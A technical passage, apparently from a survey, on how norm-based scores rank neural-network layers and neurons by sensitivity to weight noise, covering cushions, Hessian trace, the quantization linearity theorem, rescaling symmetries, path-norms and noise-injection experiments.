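The worst-case bound ranked layer 1 as the most fragile, but layer 1 is the least fragile under absolute noise. Slack in the bound explains only part of this difference, since the true worst-case changes were equal for all three layers. The rest arises because the active neuron in layer 2 averages the two errors from layer 1. An adversary would give both errors the same sign, but random errors often have opposite signs and partly cancel.

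The type of relative noise also affects the ranking. Layer 2 is the most sensitive when the noise scales with the layer and ties for the least sensitive when it scales with each weight.

### Why random noise misses the worst directions

A spectral norm measures how far a matrix stretches vectors in the direction it stretches most, and a random error is very unlikely to point that way. The average squared stretch over all directions is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of inputs. For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns might stretch one direction tenfold and preserve lengths in the other 999. An error in the stretched direction grows tenfold, but a random error typically grows by 5%. Across ten such matrices whose stretched directions are unrelated, the product of the spectral norms is ten billion, while a random error grows by about 60%.

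The random-noise formula uses the Frobenius norm of the product of the matrices, which cannot be calculated from their separate Frobenius norms. Each of these ten matrices has a Frobenius norm of 33, so multiplying the norms gives about 10¹⁵, but the product of the matrices has a Frobenius norm of only about 50.

A weight change of a given Frobenius norm moves the output most when it aligns with both the layer's input and the direction that J amplifies most. Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons in a network with ten outputs. J has ten rows, so its squared Frobenius norm is at most ten times its squared spectral norm. A random change spreads over a million weights. To first order, the worst change of the same Frobenius norm therefore moves the output at least 316 times as far as a typical random one.

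A random change to a wide enough layer also favors no particular direction. In *Uniform Sampling from High-dimensional Spectral Norm Balls*, Metel (2026) considers matrices drawn uniformly at random from those with a spectral norm of at most 1. As the number of columns grows while the number of rows stays fixed, all the singular values of such a matrix (its stretch factors in perpendicular directions) approach 1.

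### Cushions: how signal and noise travel

The formula so far gives the size of the error but not the size of the signal. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) compared the two in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. To explain why large networks do well on new data, they argued that a network that tolerates noise can be replaced by a simpler one with nearly the same outputs. Earlier proofs, such as Neyshabur and colleagues' lemma, had assumed that each layer multiplies errors by its full spectral norm.

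Their central quantity is the layer cushion. For one input, it is

(length of the layer's pre-activation values) / (Frobenius norm of the layer × length of the layer's input),

and the layer as a whole gets the smallest value over the training data. A high cushion means that the matrix has a few strong directions and that the signal lies along them, while noise spreads over all directions and mostly misses them. The cushion of the middle example layer is 1.80 / (1.58 × 2.24) = 0.51, and the other two have 0.71. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten leaves its cushion unchanged.

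The interlayer cushion applies the same idea to the part of the network between two layers. If z is the vector of pre-activation values at one layer and J is the Jacobian from there to a later layer, the cushion is the length of J·z divided by the product of J's Frobenius norm and z's length. In a ReLU network without bias terms, J·z is exactly the signal that arrives at the later layer.

Substituting both definitions into the random-noise formula gives, for a single input,

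relative squared output change ≈ σ² / (squared Frobenius norm of the layer × squared layer cushion × squared interlayer cushion to the output).

For the middle example layer, this is 2.22σ², the table's 5σ² divided by the squared output, 2.25. The formula partly supports the view that large weights drown out noise. If two layers have the same cushions, the one with the larger Frobenius norm tolerates more absolute noise. If the noise scales with the size of the layer's weights, the norm cancels and the ranking depends on the cushions and the number of weights. Checking whether two layers have the same cushions requires data, so a norm score is not enough.

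Arora and colleagues measured them on VGG-19, an image classifier without skip connections, after training it on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise with 10% of the signal's length to the input of one layer at a time, and the relative error shrank rapidly in the layers above. Training had greatly raised the layer cushions, especially from layer 8 upward, where most of the weights are. AlexNet had smaller cushions when it was trained on images with shuffled labels.

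Arora and colleagues also estimated how many parameters each VGG-19 layer needs, using a term that grows as the cushions shrink. Among the seven layers they list, this term was smallest in layer 1 and about 2,000 times as large in layer 6. The term also reflects filter sizes and the least favorable training images, so it is at best a rough guide to sensitivity. Still, the estimates give little reason to expect equal cushions across layers.

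Residual networks, which came to dominate after VGG, add a block's input to its output. Both the signal and any error in it can therefore bypass the block's weights. In a plain network without biases, ten layers that each shrink their input to a tenth of its size would reduce an error by a factor of ten billion. If the same ten layers sit in residual branches and the error is small, it ends up between 0.35 and 2.6 times its original size. The product of weight norms is then no longer an upper bound on the error's growth, and each factor must become one plus the norm of the branch.

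Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, compared simplified residual networks with plain ones on CIFAR-10. At depths of 20 and 32 layers, the residual networks had higher layer cushions in all but two layers. Yu and Tomasi counted the skip connection as part of the signal but left it out of the Frobenius norm, which is reasonable if noise affects only the trainable weights.

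They also report a far larger difference for one block of a standard 20-layer residual network, with an interlayer cushion of 0.20 compared with 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the plain version. This may be an artifact of batch normalization. If batch normalization recomputes its statistics from the input, doubling the input does not change the output, so J·z is nearly zero regardless of how well the block tolerates noise.

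A later comparison suggests that cushions give some indication of real tolerance. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) simulated residual networks on analog hardware. Networks trained to resist adversarial images lost 6.2 percentage points of accuracy on the smaller of two simulated arrays, compared with 3.4 for ordinary networks. On the larger array, the losses were 10.3 and 6.4 points respectively. The adversarially trained networks also had lower cushions in their later layers. Tao and colleagues compared whole networks and did not test whether cushions correctly rank the layers within a network by tolerance.

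### From output change to loss

The same reasoning works for the loss. For a small change in the weights,

change in loss ≈ gradient · noise + ½ × noise · H · noise,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Averaged over many draws, the gradient term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The products of noise on two different weights also average to zero, which leaves only the diagonal of H:

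expected rise in loss ≈ σ²/2 × (trace of H),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. To get the figure for one layer, the sum runs over that layer's weights alone. Engineers who round weights use related Hessian scores to assign bits.

*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) traces this analysis to Bishop's 1995 work on input noise. The result for the average holds whether or not the network is at a minimum. At a minimum, the gradient is zero, so the first-order term vanishes for every draw, and the trace cannot be negative. Away from a minimum, a particular draw can lower the loss, and the paper notes that the first-order term can have large effects during training.

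If the loss is half the squared error and the network fits its data exactly, the trace for a layer equals the average over the data of the squared length of the layer's input times the squared Frobenius norm of J. The expected rise in loss is then half the expected squared output change, so the two approaches agree.

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, the effect of noise also depends on how certain the network is about each input, which the output formula leaves out. With two classes, the loss's curvature with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is 0.149 at the example network's margin of 1.5 and 0.0066 at a margin of 5, so the same noise raises the loss about 22 times as much on the less certain input. Over a whole dataset, the Hessian trace gives most weight to inputs the network classifies with the least certainty,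 and a layer that matters mainly for those inputs can rank higher by loss than by output change.

Both formulas fail for large noise. In the example, small errors leave the inactive neuron off, but at σ = 0.5, noise on its weights typically moves its sum of −1 by 1.1. The neuron then switches on in about 19% of draws, though the formula gives it a sensitivity of zero. Even for smooth functions, the terms after the second order grow faster than σ², so doubling the noise multiplies the predicted rise by four but a cubic error by eight.

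### The linearity theorem

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, extended the second-order argument from random noise to rounding. They measure damage by perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average loss per token. For each layer, t² is the squared Frobenius norm of the weight error divided by the squared Frobenius norm of the weights. Their theorem states that for small errors

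expected perplexity ≈ original perplexity + sum over layers of (α × t²),

where α is a coefficient that belongs to the layer and does not depend on how the error arose.

The theorem assumes that the trained weights are a local minimum of perplexity, though this is unnecessary if the rounding has no bias. It also assumes that perplexity has three continuous derivatives near those weights. Finally, it assumes that Hessian entries linking different layers are negligible, and that within a layer every weight has about the same curvature and no interaction with the others. Under these conditions, only the size of a layer's error affects perplexity, not its direction.

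Independent random noise hardly needs the third assumption, because the interactions average out. If the noise on a layer of n weights has variance σ², then t² is σ²n divided by the layer's squared Frobenius norm. Matching this to the trace formula gives

α = (squared Frobenius norm of the layer) × (trace of the layer's Hessian) / (2n),

with the Hessian now taken for perplexity. For random noise, then, the linearity theorem is the Hessian-trace formula in relative units. The third assumption is what carries it over to rounding errors, which need not be random or independent.

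Malinovskii and colleagues checked that assumption on OPT-125M, a small language model with 72 weight matrices. They sampled 768 weights from a single matrix in one test and 25 weights from each of the 72 matrices in another. The Hessians of these samples were clearly dominated by their diagonals. But a single attention matrix has 589,824 weights, so off-diagonal entries only 1/590,000 as large as the diagonal ones could double the effect if their contributions all added instead of cancelling. A plot of a small sample would not reveal entries of that size.

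Rounding the weights tests the theory more directly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted perplexity was close to the measured perplexity at more than about 3 bits per weight, but diverged from it at fewer bits.

### When a layer's Frobenius norm gives the right ranking

The theorem makes it possible to say when a large layer norm indicates tolerance. Under absolute noise,

rise in perplexity ≈ σ² × α × n / (squared Frobenius norm of the layer).

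Ranking layers by Frobenius norm, with the smallest norm as the most fragile, is therefore right if α × n is the same for every layer. It is also right if α × n differs between any two layers by a smaller factor than the squared norm does. For example, if two layers of equal size have norms of 60 and 40, their squared norms differ by a factor of 2.25. With equal α, the second layer is 2.25 times as sensitive as the first. If α is three times as large for the first layer, the first is a third more sensitive than the second.

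Dividing the Frobenius norm by the square root of n, the number of weights, corrects for layer size and gives the root mean square weight. In OPT-125M, a feed-forward matrix has four times as many weights as an attention matrix. If their weights are typically the same size, the feed-forward matrix has twice the norm but the same root mean square weight, and the noise is equally large relative to the weights in both.

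The coefficients are the harder problem. In the three-layer example, the column for noise scaled to the layer plays the role of α, with output change in place of perplexity. Its values vary by a factor of 2.5, while the squared norms (2, 2.5 and 2) vary by a factor of only 1.25. A ranking based on the norms therefore lists layer 2 as the most tolerant, although that layer is the most sensitive.

Malinovskii and colleagues measure the coefficients by adding noise to one layer at a time. They use 15 noise levels, each a set fraction of the layer's norm, record the rise in perplexity and fit a straight line through zero against t². A model with 72 matrices would need 1,080 noisy evaluations, so this method loses the main advantage of a norm score, which is that it takes little compute. In a second version, they replace real text with random tokens and measure how far the model's predictions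 move from those of the original. At 3.25 bits per weight, bit widths chosen this way gave Llama 3.1 8B a perplexity of 6.39, compared with 6.36 using coefficients from Wikipedia text.

Rounding experiments suggest that the coefficients differ both within and between models. *MXSens* (2026) rounds one layer of LLaMA-2-7B at a time and finds that errors from early layers build up on the way to the output, while those from later layers stay more local. Evans and Tanner's approximation for Phi-2 gave higher sensitivities for the late layers. In *ScaleBITS* (2026), Llama3 and Qwen3 have a few exceptionally sensitive layers near the beginning, the end or both, a very different pattern from Gemma2's. These measurements depend on both α and the size of the rounding error, so they don't estimate α directly. But they don't support treating α as constant or guessing it from a layer's position.

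### How far the theorem reaches

In the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, Jokar (2026) interprets the theorem as covering only errors in the weights, not in the activations, which many systems also round. The theorem also uses the weight error itself, whereas common rounding methods minimize the error in a layer's output on sample data. The two errors are proportional within a layer only if the layer's inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong in all directions. Jokar adds that at very low bit widths, single-layer errors may rank methods in the opposite order to the full model's perplexity.

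*ScaleBITS* starts from a model with every layer at 3 bits and measures how much the loss changes when one layer returns to 16 bits. In that setting, derivatives taken at the original weights no longer describe the loss accurately. A coefficient measured by disturbing one layer of an intact model may likewise be wrong once the other layers are badly damaged.

Researchers disagree about whether the effects of different layers add up. *FAMPWQ* (2026) rounded two pairs of layers in LLaMA-7B to 3 bits, one pair adjacent and one far apart. For each pair, the sum of the separate perplexity increases matched the joint increase to within 0.1%. Even if all 496 pairs in a 32-layer model interacted that strongly and in the same direction, the total would be off by about 3%. That estimate assumes that these two pairs are typical and that interactions among three or more layers are negligible.

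*TWLA* (2026) argues that additivity often fails in language models, most severely at 2 to 4 bits, because rounding one layer shifts the inputs of the next. Its method chooses bit widths for activations, which the linearity theorem does not cover, so both results may be right. *TWLA* adds a penalty for each pair of neighboring layers, while *CoopQ* (2025) estimates interactions between all pairs and shrinks the noisy estimates. *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) calls it an open question whether such interactions can change the bit allocation that single-layer sensitivities would produce.

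## How rescaling and normalization change norms without changing the function

Norm scores depend on the weights, but many sets of weights compute the same function. In a ReLU network, rescaling can make a neuron's incoming norm arbitrarily large or small without changing any output. This is a serious objection to norm scores, but how much it matters depends on the kind of perturbation.

### Rescaling one neuron

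For any positive number λ, ReLU(λz) = λ × ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) by λ therefore multiplies its output by λ, and dividing its outgoing weights by λ cancels the change. The same rescaling works for leaky ReLU and linear neurons.

Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons and one output. The neurons have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights 1 and 0.1, so the input (1, 1) gives an output of 1.1. Multiplying neuron 1's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves this output unchanged, because the neuron now outputs 10 instead of 1 and its outgoing weight of 0.1 turns this back into 1. The network's output also stays the same for every other input, but neuron 1's incoming norm has risen from 1 to 10.

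Suppose each of neuron 1's incoming weights receives absolute noise with variance σ². The squared length of the input is 2, so the random-noise formula gives an output variance of 2σ² times the squared outgoing weight. Rescaling shrinks the outgoing weight, which reduces the output variance from 2σ² to 0.02σ². Under relative noise, with a standard deviation of r times each weight, only the nonzero weight changes. Rescaling raises the variance of its noise from r² to 100r², but the smaller outgoing weight keeps the output variance at r². The table gives the results for noise on each neuron's incoming weights in turn.

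| Network | Incoming norms | Outgoing norms | Output variance, absolute noise | Output variance, relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.1 | 2σ² and 0.02σ² | r² and 0.01r² |
| Neuron 1 rescaled | 10 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.02σ² and 0.02σ² | r² and 0.01r² |

Sensitivity to absolute noise therefore depends on the weights and can differ between networks that compute the same function. A score for absolute noise should change under rescaling to reflect this. Sensitivity to relative noise stays the same, so a score for relative noise should too. The incoming norm is unsuitable as a score for relative noise because rescaling changes it. The product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing norms is suitable. It is 1 for neuron 1 and 0.1 for neuron 2 in both networks, and the squares of these values match the relative-noise variances.

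The incoming norm is also an unreliable measure of sensitivity to absolute noise. Rescaling a single neuron to have a larger incoming norm makes it less sensitive, but comparing the norms of different neurons can be misleading. In the original network, the neurons have equal incoming norms, yet their sensitivities differ by a factor of a hundred. After rescaling, their sensitivities are equal, although their incoming norms differ by a factor of ten. The outgoing norm ranks the neurons correctly in both networks.

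Rescaling also shifts sensitivity to noise from the incoming weights to the outgoing weight. Noise on the outgoing weight is multiplied by the neuron's own output, so its contribution to the output variance rises from σ² to 100σ². With small noise on all three of neuron 1's weights, the total variance rises from 3σ² to about 100σ². For a general scaling factor λ, the total is 2σ²/λ² + λ²σ², which is lowest at λ = 1.19, close to the original scaling of λ = 1.

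Rescaling can reduce rounding error. At 4 bits, with one grid for the output row, the original outgoing weights (1, 0.1) have a grid step of 1/7, so 0.1 rounds to 0.143. After rescaling, the weights are (0.1, 0.1) and both fall exactly on the grid. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that some rounding methods exploit this by first evening out the weight ranges of adjacent layers.

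Training steps are another perturbation whose size does not scale with the size of the weights. With the optimizer Adam, step size is largely independent of the scale of the gradients, so a rescaled matrix receives steps of about the same size as before. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026), rescaling pairs of matrices in a language model with 123.8 million parameters barely changed its loss when training resumed, but after further training its perplexity was 3.78 higher than that of the unscaled control. Periodically restoring the balance between the matrices brought the perplexity within 0.02 of the control's.

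### Products of layer norms

Multiplying a whole layer by λ and dividing the next layer by λ leaves the product of their norms unchanged for any norm. Rescaling a single neuron can change the product, because a layer's norm depends on several neurons. The table shows this for the two-neuron network, using maximum neuron norms.

| Factor λ for neuron 1 | Hidden layer's norm | Output layer's norm | Product |
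|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.11 | 11 |

Each product is a valid bound on error growth, but the network computes the same function in every row, so the higher products are only looser bounds. There is no limit to how loose the bound can get.

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying each layer's weights by a positive factor leaves the function unchanged if the factors multiply to 1. The product of the layer norms also stays the same, but suitable factors can put the individual norms in any order, so the function does not determine how the layers rank by norm.

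### The dispute over flat minima

The objection comes from a debate about why trained networks do well on new data. One popular explanation was that training finds flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most definitions of flatness depend on how the weights are scaled.

If the first weight matrix of a network with one hidden layer is multiplied by α and the second is divided by α, the Hessian entries for the first matrix shrink by a factor of α² and those for the second grow by the same factor. Unless the Hessian is zero, a suitable α can therefore make its trace as large as desired. Another definition of sharpness uses the highest loss within a distance ε of the minimum. If rescaling shrinks the first matrix to a norm of ε, a perturbation of that size can set the matrix to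 zero, and the network then outputs a constant.

All these rescaled networks make the same predictions on new data, so flatness in this sense cannot by itself explain good generalization. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for a version of sharpness that searches only a random subspace of the weights. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) later found that flatness guarantees generalization in some settings with two-layer ReLU networks but not in others.

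The argument is weaker against claims about perturbations, because tolerance to absolute noise depends on the weights as well as the function, while generalization depends only on the function. If rescaling increases the Hessian trace, noise of a fixed size raises the loss more. For relative noise, the expected rise is r²/2 times the sum, over all weights, of the squared weight times its diagonal Hessian entry. Rescaling multiplies one factor by λ² and the other by 1/λ², so the sum does not change.

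### Normalization layers

With batch normalization, the incoming weights can be rescaled without changing the next layer. Batch normalization subtracts a channel's mean over a batch of data and divides by the channel's standard deviation. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 also multiplies the standard deviation by 10, so the result stays the same, apart from a slight difference caused by a small constant that prevents division by zero. This insensitivity to scale probably explains why weights grew so much more with batch normalization in Borras and colleagues' noisy training.

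After training, the network normally uses a stored mean μ and standard deviation s. A channel with pre-activation value z then passes on

γ × (z − μ) / s + β,

where γ and β are learned numbers. Since this is only a multiplication and a shift, engineers often "fold" it into the layer by multiplying the channel's weights by γ/s and adjusting the bias. With γ = 2 and s = 10, the weights (3, 4) become (0.6, 0.8), and their L2 norm falls from 5 to 1. A channel with weights (0.3, 0.4), the same γ and s = 1 has the same folded weights.

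Which norm to use depends on which weights the noise affects. If a chip stores the folded weights, the two channels tolerate the same amount of noise. If the noise affects the unfolded weights and s stays fixed, the first channel multiplies the noise by 0.2 and the second by 2. The first channel, which has ten times the unfolded norm, then tolerates ten times as much noise, consistent with the view that large weights drown out noise.

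Transformers usually use layer normalization or a simpler variant, RMSNorm. Both rescale the vector that enters a block and then multiply each entry by a learned gain. Folding the gains into the next matrix can change which neuron has the larger norm. For example, if two neurons have incoming weights (3, 1) and (4, 0), their L2 norms are 3.16 and 4. If the gains are 1 and 4, folding them in changes the weights to (3, 4) and (4, 0), with norms of 5 and 4. The network still computes the same function, provided the gains are folded into every matrix that multiplies the normalized vector, including the query, key and value matrices in an attention block.

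### Which transformer weights have this freedom

An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token and uses their dot products to set each token's attention weight. It then averages the tokens' value vectors with these weights, and an output matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. The feed-forward layers between attention blocks have an up projection, which increases the vector's dimension, and a down projection, which reduces it again. SwiGLU, a common gated design, multiplies the up projection's output entry by entry by a gate computed with another matrix and a smooth activation function.

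Kim lists which pairs can trade scale exactly.

| Pair | Permitted change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | Multiply one by c and divide the other by c | Only their dot products affect the output |
| Value and output matrices | The same | Averaging the values is linear |
| Up and down projections with ReLU | The same | ReLU preserves positive factors |
| Up and down projections in SwiGLU | The same, leaving the gate unchanged | The up projection's output enters linearly |
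| Up and down projections with GELU | None | GELU does not preserve positive factors |

The biases of the query, key, value and up projections must be scaled by the same factors as their matrices. When several query heads share one key and value head, the whole group must use the same factor. Rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys, do not interfere with the scaling.

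Attention weights can be changed in more ways than rescaling by a single factor. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a basic head computes the same function when any invertible matrix and its inverse are inserted between its query and key matrices, or between its value and output matrices. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that rotary embeddings limit query–key rotations to separate two-dimensional planes but leave value–output rotations free.

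A rotation preserves the Frobenius and spectral norms of a matrix but can change the norms of its rows. For example, two value neurons with weights (3, 0) and (0, 1) have L2 norms of 3 and 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives both neurons a norm of 2.24, and rotating the output matrix to match keeps the function the same. Ranking individual value neurons by norm is therefore hard to justify for any purpose that depends only on the function.

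Some parts of a network can't be rescaled this way without changing the function. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, fixes the scale of the feed-forward neurons. In a SwiGLU layer, scale can't be moved between the gate and the up projection, because multiplying the input to the gate's activation function by a factor does not multiply its output by the same factor. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) shows that scale could be moved if the gate used ReLU. Kim also excludes state-space blocks such as Mamba's, where a step size that depends on the input enters nonlinearly. Sigmoid neurons can't be rescaled either, so the objection does not apply to El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound on neuron failures, which uses the largest outgoing weight. Without a rescaling symmetry, the norm has a fixed meaning, but it may still predict sensitivity poorly.

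### A bound based on paths

Rescaling a neuron does not change the product of the weights along any path from an input to an output, because if the path passes through that neuron, one weight is multiplied by λ and the next is divided by λ. The path-norm is the sum of the absolute values of these products over all paths, so it does not change either. In the two-neuron network, the nonzero products are 1 and 0.1, so the path-norm is 1.1 for every choice of λ.

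Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, use these values to limit the effect of a weight change. The path-metric is the sum, over all paths, of the absolute difference between a path's old and new values. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

sum of absolute output changes ≤ max(largest absolute input entry, 1) × path-metric.

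Paths can also start at biases. The theorem covers convolutions, pooling, skip connections and batch normalization, but not attention, so it does not apply to transformers.

The path-metric compares two sets of weights, so it gives sensible results for both absolute and relative changes. If neuron 1's nonzero incoming weight falls by 0.1, the path-metric is 0.1 in the original network and 0.01 in the rescaled one. If the weight falls by 10% instead, the path-metric is 0.1 in both networks. For the input (1, 1), each value equals the change in the output.

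The theorem requires that no weight change sign, although weights may become zero. A network with a single path shows why. With two weights of 1 it computes ReLU(x), and with two weights of −1 it computes −ReLU(−x). The path has a value of 1 in both cases, so the path-metric between the two networks is zero, but their outputs differ for every nonzero input.

Pruning and ordinary rounding meet this condition. Relative noise with r = 0.1 almost always does, because a weight changes sign only if the random draw is more than ten standard deviations from zero. Absolute noise will usually break the condition in a large layer, where many weights may be smaller than the noise. A weight of size σ changes sign in about 16% of draws. Splitting the change into two steps still gives a bound, because each step meets the condition. The first step sets the weights that change sign to zero, and the second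 moves them to their new values. In the single-path example with an input of 1, this bound is 2 and the true change is 1.

A single forward pass computes the path-norm if all weights are replaced by their absolute values, all inputs by ones and max-pooling by sums. Adding up the paths one by one would be impractical, since three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons give a billion paths between each input and output. When every weight moves toward zero, as in pruning or rounding toward zero, the path-metric is exactly the difference between the old and new path-norms, so two forward passes are enough to compute it. For noise that enlarges some weights and shrinks others, this difference is only a lower bound on the path-metric and cannot guarantee that the output change is small.

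Gonon and colleagues also compare the path-metric with bounds that use maximum neuron norms. Take a fully connected network with L layers of at most W neurons each, in which no maximum neuron norm exceeds R (with R at least 1) and no weight changes by more than ε. Their Lemma 3.4 states that

path-metric ≤ L × W² × R^(L−1) × ε.

If the largest input entry is at least 1 and no weight changes sign, the resulting bound on the output is more than L times smaller than an earlier bound based on the same norms. The path-metric itself can be smaller still, by any factor, because rescaling can increase R and ε without changing the path-metric.

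The sum over paths is still a worst-case bound. It includes paths through inactive neurons, so it overestimated the effect of changes to layer 1 in the three-layer example.

### Path-magnitude pruning

The path-norm also gives a score for single weights, called the path-magnitude, which can be computed without data. A weight's path-magnitude is the sum of the absolute values of all paths through it, which equals the drop in the path-norm if the weight is removed.

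In the rescaled two-neuron network, both outgoing weights are 0.1, so pruning by weight size gives them the same priority. Removing neuron 1's outgoing weight would lower the output from 1.1 to 0.1, while removing neuron 2's would lower it only to 1. The weights' path-magnitudes, 1 and 0.1, equal these drops in output.

Gonon and colleagues tested the score on ResNet-18, trained on the ImageNet dataset. They used the trained network to choose which weights to remove, reset the rest to their values after five epochs (passes through the training data), and retrained the network for 85 epochs. In another test, they multiplied channels by random factors of 1, 128 or 4,096 before pruning by weight size. They compensated for these factors in the next layer and adjusted the batch normalization in between. The unpruned network was 67.7% accurate.

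| Weights removed | Path-magnitude | Weight size | Weight size after random rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

Pruning by path magnitude gives the same results with and without rescaling. On the network as trained, pruning by weight size gave slightly higher accuracy at every pruning level, so removing the dependence on scale did not improve accuracy. Removing that dependence protects against a rescaling that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce but that someone could easily apply to manipulate a score. Because the networks were retrained after pruning, the figures are also weak evidence of the immediate damage from removing the weights.

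Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, scores each weight by half its squared value times its diagonal Hessian entry. Gonon and colleagues prove that this exact score, like path-magnitude, does not change under rescaling, but they show that a common fast estimate of it does. The sum of the exact scores over all weights, multiplied by r², is the expected rise in loss under relative noise of size r. Computing the scores requires data, however, so they are not norm scores.

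### Choosing a standard scaling

Another remedy is to put every network into a standard scaling before computing norms. Some pairs of matrices can be rescaled by inverse factors without changing the function. Kim proves that for each such pair, exactly one scaling gives both matrices the same Frobenius norm. If their norms are 8 and 2, for example, dividing the first matrix by 2 and doubling the second gives both a norm of 4.

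Training may already bring a network close to such a balance. It often includes weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes this penalty but not the loss. At a minimum of the loss plus the penalty, no rescaling can reduce the penalty, so the neuron's incoming and outgoing L2 norms must be equal. Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic balancing*, prove this for recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, but the argument also works for feedforward ones. Training may stop before it reaches a minimum, however, and the argument fails for neurons followed by batch normalization.

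Attention matrices in public models also appear to be fairly well balanced. In the eight models Kim examined, balancing each pair of matrices required rescaling by a factor between 0.837 and 1.077, so the norms in a pair differed by a factor of at most about 1.4.

Balancing a network changes what a large incoming norm indicates. In the two-neuron network, balancing leaves neuron 1 with incoming and outgoing norms of 1 and gives neuron 2 norms of 0.32. Absolute noise on the incoming weights then produces an output variance of 2σ² through neuron 1 and 0.2σ² through neuron 2, so the neuron with the larger norm is more fragile. This is because each neuron's incoming norm now equals its outgoing norm, which determines how strongly its errors reach the output. In a balanced network, a large incoming norm should therefore tend to indicate fragility under both absolute and relative noise, as long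 as the neurons are active on similar inputs and the later layers treat them alike.

A standard scaling makes a score reproducible but not necessarily useful. Kim pruned two versions of a text classifier that made identical predictions, the original and an arbitrarily rescaled copy. Pruning removed the 15% of attention heads with the smallest gradients, which also depend on scaling. Only 4 of the 22 removed heads differed between the versions, but the original's accuracy fell to 50.92%, close to chance, while the rescaled copy's was still 94.84%. Balancing made both versions lose the same heads, but Kim warns that removing those heads can still harm accuracy.

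Different standards can also give different rankings. Instead of balancing each neuron, one could rescale all hidden neurons to an incoming L1 norm of 1, as Gonon and colleagues do for one of their bounds. The incoming norms would then be identical and could not be used to rank the neurons. If absolute noise affects the weights stored on a device, a ranking from a rescaled copy applies to that device only if engineers load the rescaled weights onto it.

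## Experiments that add noise to trained weights

In theory, a norm score ranks units correctly under certain conditions, but experiments are needed to check whether trained networks meet them. The experimenter adds noise to one unit at a time, restoring the original weights in between, and compares the units' ranking by measured sensitivity with their ranking by norm score.

### Choices that affect the result

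The experiment has to use the kind of noise the score is meant for, because the same layers can rank differently under absolute and relative noise. Layer size also matters, because noise of the same size on every weight produces a larger total perturbation in a layer with more weights.

These experiments need several noise sizes. Measurement error hides the differences between units if the noise is too weak, and noise that is too strong reduces the network to chance performance whichever unit it is added to.

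Results from a single random draw can also be misleading. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, put random values into one matrix of a compressed Llama model whose perplexity had been 12.32. One of their tables lists the resulting perplexity as 20.98 and another as 13.22, apparently from two draws of the same condition. The increase in perplexity is almost ten times as large in the first table as in the second.

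Disagreement between noise draws limits how high a correlation can get. If the sensitivities from two independent draws correlate at 0.64, even a score that matched the true sensitivities perfectly would correlate with either set at only about √0.64 = 0.8. When there are few units, a ranking can also be right by chance, and a random ranking of three layers has a one in six chance of being exactly right.

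Recording the margin along with the loss helps, because noise can raise the loss on inputs that the network already gets wrong without changing any answer. But even a careful experiment that adds noise to one layer at a time misses interactions between layers. Noise on an analog chip affects every layer at once, and the sum of the separate effects may predict the combined effect poorly.

### Are large weights the sensitive ones?

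Chen and colleagues tested the simplest norm score, the absolute value of a single weight. They use "neuron" to mean one entry of a weight matrix, so their results do not directly concern the norms of whole neurons. They trained LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, which has 60,000 images in 100 classes. They then ranked all the weights in each network, excluding biases, in a single list.

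They compared this list with a ranking by the accuracy the network loses without each weight. On CIFAR-10, the top tenths of the two lists overlapped by about a quarter, the highest overlap for any tenth. Narrowing the comparison to the top 1–2% of weights did not increase the overlap on CIFAR-10, but it did on Mini-ImageNet. The paper's overlap formula does not fit the reported figures. It counts weights cumulatively, and the two complete lists contain the same weights, so its values would have to average 100% over the ten tenths. The figures make sense only as the share of weights that fall in the same tenth of both lists.

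In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed only the weights in one tenth of the list, but changed all of those. They added or subtracted a constant, or scaled each weight up or down in proportion to its size. As a control, they did the same to a random tenth of the weights and averaged the results over ten draws.

The paper's figures are almost certainly shares of the total damage across the ten tenths and the random control. In 15 of the 16 rows, these eleven figures add up to 100, give or take rounding. The paper labels them as accuracy losses in percentage points, which can't be right because some exceed 70 for a network whose accuracy on Mini-ImageNet was only about 40%. They therefore do not support the abstract's claim of "45-80% accuracy degradation". The table gives some of the shares for ResNet-18, in percent.

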